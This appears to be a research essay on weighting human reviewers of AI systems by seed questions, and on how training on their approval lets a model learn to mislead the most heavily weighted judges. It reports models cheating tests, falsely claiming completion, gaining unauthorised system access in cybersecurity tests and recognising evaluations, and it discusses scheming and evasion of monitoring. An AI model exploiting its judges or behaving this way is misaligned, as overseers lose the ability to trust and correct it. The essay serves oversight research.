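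Even a high correlation would only relate judges' performance on one set of checkable items to their performance on another. Jain and colleagues relied on trained fact-checkers for the correct answers, Recchia and colleagues on specialists, and Rahman and colleagues on published research. The hard items in these experiments were ones that the judge could not easily check but somebody else could. Jain and colleagues expect correct answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and note that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them.

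Researchers could get closer to the real problem by recording judgments before anyone knows the answers, as forecasting tournaments do. The imaginary company could ask its reviewers about suspicious actions by the new model that its engineers have not yet explained, then score the reviewers once the engineers finish investigating. It could still score them only on the cases the engineers resolved.

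## Overseeing systems that adapt to their judges

In most experiments on judging AI answers, the verdicts could not change the model because it was already finished. During training, however, the model learns from the verdicts. In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether developers could improve this training signal by weighting it by raters' confidence. It suggests counting a person's hesitant choices for less than their confident ones, or giving poorly calibrated people less weight than well-calibrated ones. The second method applies performance weighting to training.

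The agenda assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. The volcanologists on Montserrat also knew less than they needed to, but they had no effect on which way the lava dome collapsed. A model trained on a panel's approval changes in response to the panel, and most of all to the members with the most weight. Those members' seed scores measure only how well they judged an earlier model, or someone's imitation of its mistakes.

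### Why skill may not carry over

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next agents safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research. They focus on how to train the agents and only briefly mention selecting and training judges, which they consider probably insufficient because human judgment is limited. But four of their concerns also apply to weights based on seeds.

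Much of the work consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. Organisers can write seed questions most easily for tasks that have clear criteria and that people judge reliably, such as checking a proof, so the weights will favour people who are good at those. If the organiser uses expert opinion as the answer key for a fuzzy question, the weights will favour people who share the experts' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. A seed test in 1880 could have ranked physicists by their skill in optics, but the best scorers would probably have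 believed in the aether too. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but a developer that makes a similar one about an AI system might deploy the system before any later result exposes the error.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Engineers who plant flaws by hand will mostly plant the kinds of mistakes people make, so reviewers will earn weight for catching human mistakes.

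Training on human feedback adds what Bowkis and colleagues call optimisation pressure. The agent learns to produce work that looks correct, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can reverse a ranking of reviewers. Suppose that half of a model's flaws are coding bugs and half are misleading statistics. Reviewer A catches 90 per cent of the bugs and 20 per cent of the misleading statistics, while reviewer B catches half of each. On seeds with this mix, A scores 55 per cent and B scores 50, so A gets more weight. Suppose the developer then trains the model on A's verdicts, and this reduces each kind of flaw by the rate at which A catches it. Bugs fall by 90 per cent and misleading statistics by 20, so misleading statistics make up 89 per cent of the remaining flaws. A now catches only 28 per cent of flaws while B still catches 50, so the old scores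 rank them in the wrong order even though neither reviewer has changed.

The fourth reason concerns how reviewers add up evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some reason to think an agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose a reviewer starts from even odds and each paper alone would double the odds against scheming. If the papers were independent, the probability of scheming would fall to 0.1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that their shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5 per cent, or fifty times as high.

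Seed questions about one paper at a time cannot show which reviewers would overlook this. Weighting reviewers by their scores on such questions might even give the wrong people more weight, as in the two studies of quantiles and dependence that Hanea and Nane cite. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on sets of correlated events, and an organiser could give human reviewers the same test.

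Their paper is mostly an argument about what could happen. They accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. Organisers can still make good seeds from such crude errors.

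The four reasons also don't count equally against weighting. A mistake shared by the whole panel defeats equal weights too. Unfamiliar errors and correlated evidence make seed scores less informative, so an organiser who weights by those scores loses some of the benefit of averaging and gains little. Optimisation pressure is the threat most specific to weighting, and it grows as the weights concentrate on fewer people.

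### How many judges are left

A simple measure of concentration is the effective number of judges,

J = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

where the weights add up to 1. Ten judges with equal weights count as 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10. Two judges with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 count as 1/(0.9801 + 0.0001) = 1.02, or about one. The imaginary company's forecaster and security engineer, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, count as 1.9. If the judges' errors are independent and equally large, a weighted panel is exactly as reliable as J judges with equal weights. In a third of the first 45 Delft panels, one expert had all the weight, so J was 1.

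For a fixed target, a low J means less averaging. In training it also means that a model can win approval by misleading fewer people. Suppose that sound answers win approval from judges who hold 75 per cent of the weight. Training will then favour a flawed kind of answer if the judges it misleads hold more than 75 per cent. Suppose also that the model tries 100 kinds of flaw in the course of training:

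| Panel (equal weights within each) | Kinds of flaw that beat sound answers | Chance that at least one of 100 kinds does |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, misled by 5% of kinds | 5% | 99% |
| Two such judges, with independent errors | 0.25% | 22% |
| Ten weaker judges, each misled by 30% of kinds, with independent errors | 0.16% | 15% |
| The same ten, if another 2% of kinds mislead them all | 2.2% | 89% |

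The single judge in the first row would be a good choice for a volcano panel, where the error rate would stay at 5 per cent. But training reinforces whatever wins approval, so a model will almost certainly learn to exploit a 5 per cent weakness. Ten people who are each six times as easy to mislead are much safer, as long as they have different weaknesses. The last row shows that even a small shared weakness is enough to lose that protection. Real training does not try a fixed list of independent flaws, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

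Weighting can also make a panel harder to mislead. Suppose that eight of ten raters approve tidy programs that fail, and only two notice the failure. With equal weights, these programs win 80 per cent approval, compared with 75 per cent for sound ones, so training rewards the model for writing them. If the seeds include programs of this kind, the two careful raters might earn weights of 0.4 each and the others 0.025 each. Approval for the failing programs then drops to 20 per cent, although J falls from 10 to 3.1, because J measures how much averaging remains, not whether the remaining judges are good. Concentrating the weights is worth the risk when most of the panel shares a weakness that the seeds can expose, but it is dangerous when the judges have different weaknesses and the seeds expose only some of them.

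The company in the example faces less of this pressure because it asks its reviewers for one decision about a finished model. But it could create some by accident if its staff revise the safety case until the reviewer with the most weight accepts it. Any remaining objections would then be ones that reviewer would never have raised.

### Seeds that keep up with the model

The obvious remedy is to test judges on the kinds of flaw the current model produces. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The exercise is meant to show which errors escape which review methods, but it would also supply planted errors for testing judges. These would probably be closer to the model's own flaws than errors planted by engineers. But the agent would still have made them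 on request, and a model whose training has removed the detectable flaws may make different ones.

Organisers can avoid using artificial flaws by asking questions that are hard today but will be settled later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides an example. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An organiser could have asked reviewers that day how many more incidents a fuller search would find. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

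This would have been a good seed because it tests how much a reviewer trusts a search that has found little, and many safety arguments depend on such searches. But the answer key is imperfect. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter flagged, so the final count depends partly on the judgment of an AI system from the same developer.

Completed research is another source of questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. An organiser could likewise show reviewers the plan and early results of a finished but unpublished project and ask what it found. Such questions become available slowly. They are also a biased sample, because a flaw that nobody discovers cannot become a seed, and training on approval tends to leave such flaws.

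Seeds become less useful once the developer trains the model on them, because the model may stop making those mistakes and make others. Organisers therefore need to keep the seeds out of the training data and replace them for each new model. Testing reviewers on each new set takes a lot of time. If five reviewers each spent half a day on each of 20 hidden flaws, one round would take 50 working days in total. A reviewer who caught 70 per cent of the 20 flaws would still have a score with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

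Keeping the seed questions secret also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot check the resulting weights. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. The organiser could publish each set of seed questions after retiring it, which would let outsiders check the previous weights but not the ones in use.

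### Limits on one judge's influence

Separate weights for each subject would help in the example with reviewers A and B, because A would get more weight on bugs and B on statistics. However, they require enough seeds in every subject, and averaging them across subjects can hide how concentrated they are. If each of ten judges has nearly all the weight in a different one of ten subjects, everyone's average weight is 0.1, and J calculated from those averages is 10. Within each subject J is about 1, so the model has to mislead only one person at a time. The organiser should therefore calculate J separately for each subject.

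A cap takes less work because it needs no extra seeds. If no judge's weight can exceed c, the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed c either, so J is at least 1/c. A cap of 0.25 therefore guarantees at least four effective judges. In the example with the failing programs, it would reduce the two careful raters' weights from 0.4 to 0.25 each and raise J from 3.1 to 6.4. The failing programs would then get 50 per cent approval, still well below the 75 per cent for sound ones. A cap of 0.1 would restore equal weights, and the failing programs would again get more approval than the sound ones.

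Shrinkage pulls the weights back towards equality more smoothly. If one judge on a panel of ten has all the weight, moving halfway to equal weights leaves that judge with 0.55 and raises J from 1 to 3.1. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how quickly seed scores go out of date as the model changes, which nobody appears to have measured. Until then, a moderate cap seems a sensible default for weights used in training, because it does little harm when the seeds are good and limits the damage when they are bad.

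A developer could also keep some of its best judges out of training and ask them only to check the result. The model could not have learned to exploit weaknesses that only these judges have. However, the developer would lose their help in training, and the model could still have learned to exploit weaknesses they share with the judges used in training.

### Asking each expert about one field

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes another approach, in which no one has to judge the whole task. It builds on the observation that specialists can often rule something out in their own field without knowing the right answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

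Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. The organiser then takes the questions where the specialist said no and counts how often the AI had avoided the rejected option. This share, q, overstates the AI's accuracy, because the AI can avoid one wrong option by choosing another. The corrected estimate is

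accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q at 90 per cent, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 per cent. If the specialists are right about their own fields, the estimate is correct on average, even though nobody has given a full answer to any of the questions used.

This method requires more judgments, because ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. To match the precision of full answers, the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many in this example and 12.4 times with ten options. Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on finance and medical benchmarks, and that the estimates also worked as a signal for improving an AI system.

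Specialists do not need to see the AI's answer, so they cannot defer to it. But the effective number of judges in each field is again one. Suppose that the AI's true accuracy is 70 per cent and that, when it chooses a wrong option, the specialist for that option would wrongly confirm it half the time. The estimated accuracy would then be 84 per cent, or 100 per cent if the specialists would confirm every wrong option the AI chooses. Training on this signal would push the AI towards wrong options that specialists confirm. Asking two specialists in each field would reduce this danger but double the cost.

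The method also assumes that the right answer is among the options, which is reasonable for an exam question but a strong assumption for a safety argument. A network specialist, a statistician and a monitoring engineer could each correctly report no danger in their own field while a model exploited a gap between those fields.

### Seeds for a judgment METR has made

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a judgment much like the one the imaginary company needs. The three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the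 models' capabilities were limited. However, they thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Nobody can score that conclusion as it stands, because it is a verbal rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The argument behind the rating is easier to test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out its eight claims, which cover eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or a model copying itself to outside computers. Several of the claims depend on the first, that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If it is true, the absence of any sign of a danger is good evidence that the danger is absent. Seeds could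 exist for at least five of the claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Possible seed question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | How often did earlier models evade the monitoring when told to try? | The newest model may be better at it |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | What will Anthropic find in transcripts it has not yet reviewed? | Such questions are rare |
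| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | How many deliberately misaligned models did auditors catch? | Natural misalignment may be subtler |
| Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm in most cases | What share of planted sabotage did the monitoring miss? | People chose the kinds of sabotage |
| The eight pathways are sufficient | Did any later incident follow a different pathway? | Years may pass without an answer |

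The second row describes a real opportunity. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute had described the incident on 4 August, so the basic facts were too well known to use as seeds. But Anthropic did not publish its own analysis until 23 October, three days after the METR review. Before then, an organiser could have asked reviewers to predict specific findings in it.

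METR's other work suggests another source of questions with known answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. With Anthropic's permission, an organiser could ask reviewers who had not seen this evidence to predict some of the redacted figures. Much of the evidence was ambiguous, so only plain counts and measurements would be suitable. These questions would still mostly test judgment about the speed of research, so a reviewer could do well on them but be poor at recognising hidden aims.

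Seeds taken from safety tests have a related weakness. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns how models behave in those tests, which is useful only if the tests measure honesty. The same is true of a human reviewer who predicts the results well. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, a reviewer could earn a high weight by correctly predicting good behaviour that occurs only in tests.

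Seed questions are easiest to find about the limits of what the models could do, which was the consideration that mattered most to the METR reviewers. Reviewers can forecast the next model's capabilities and learn within months whether they were right. As those capabilities grow, any claim that the risk is low must depend more on the safeguards and on the absence of hidden aims. The highest weights might then go to the people who best forecast capabilities, even though the decision depends more on judging safeguards and hidden aims.
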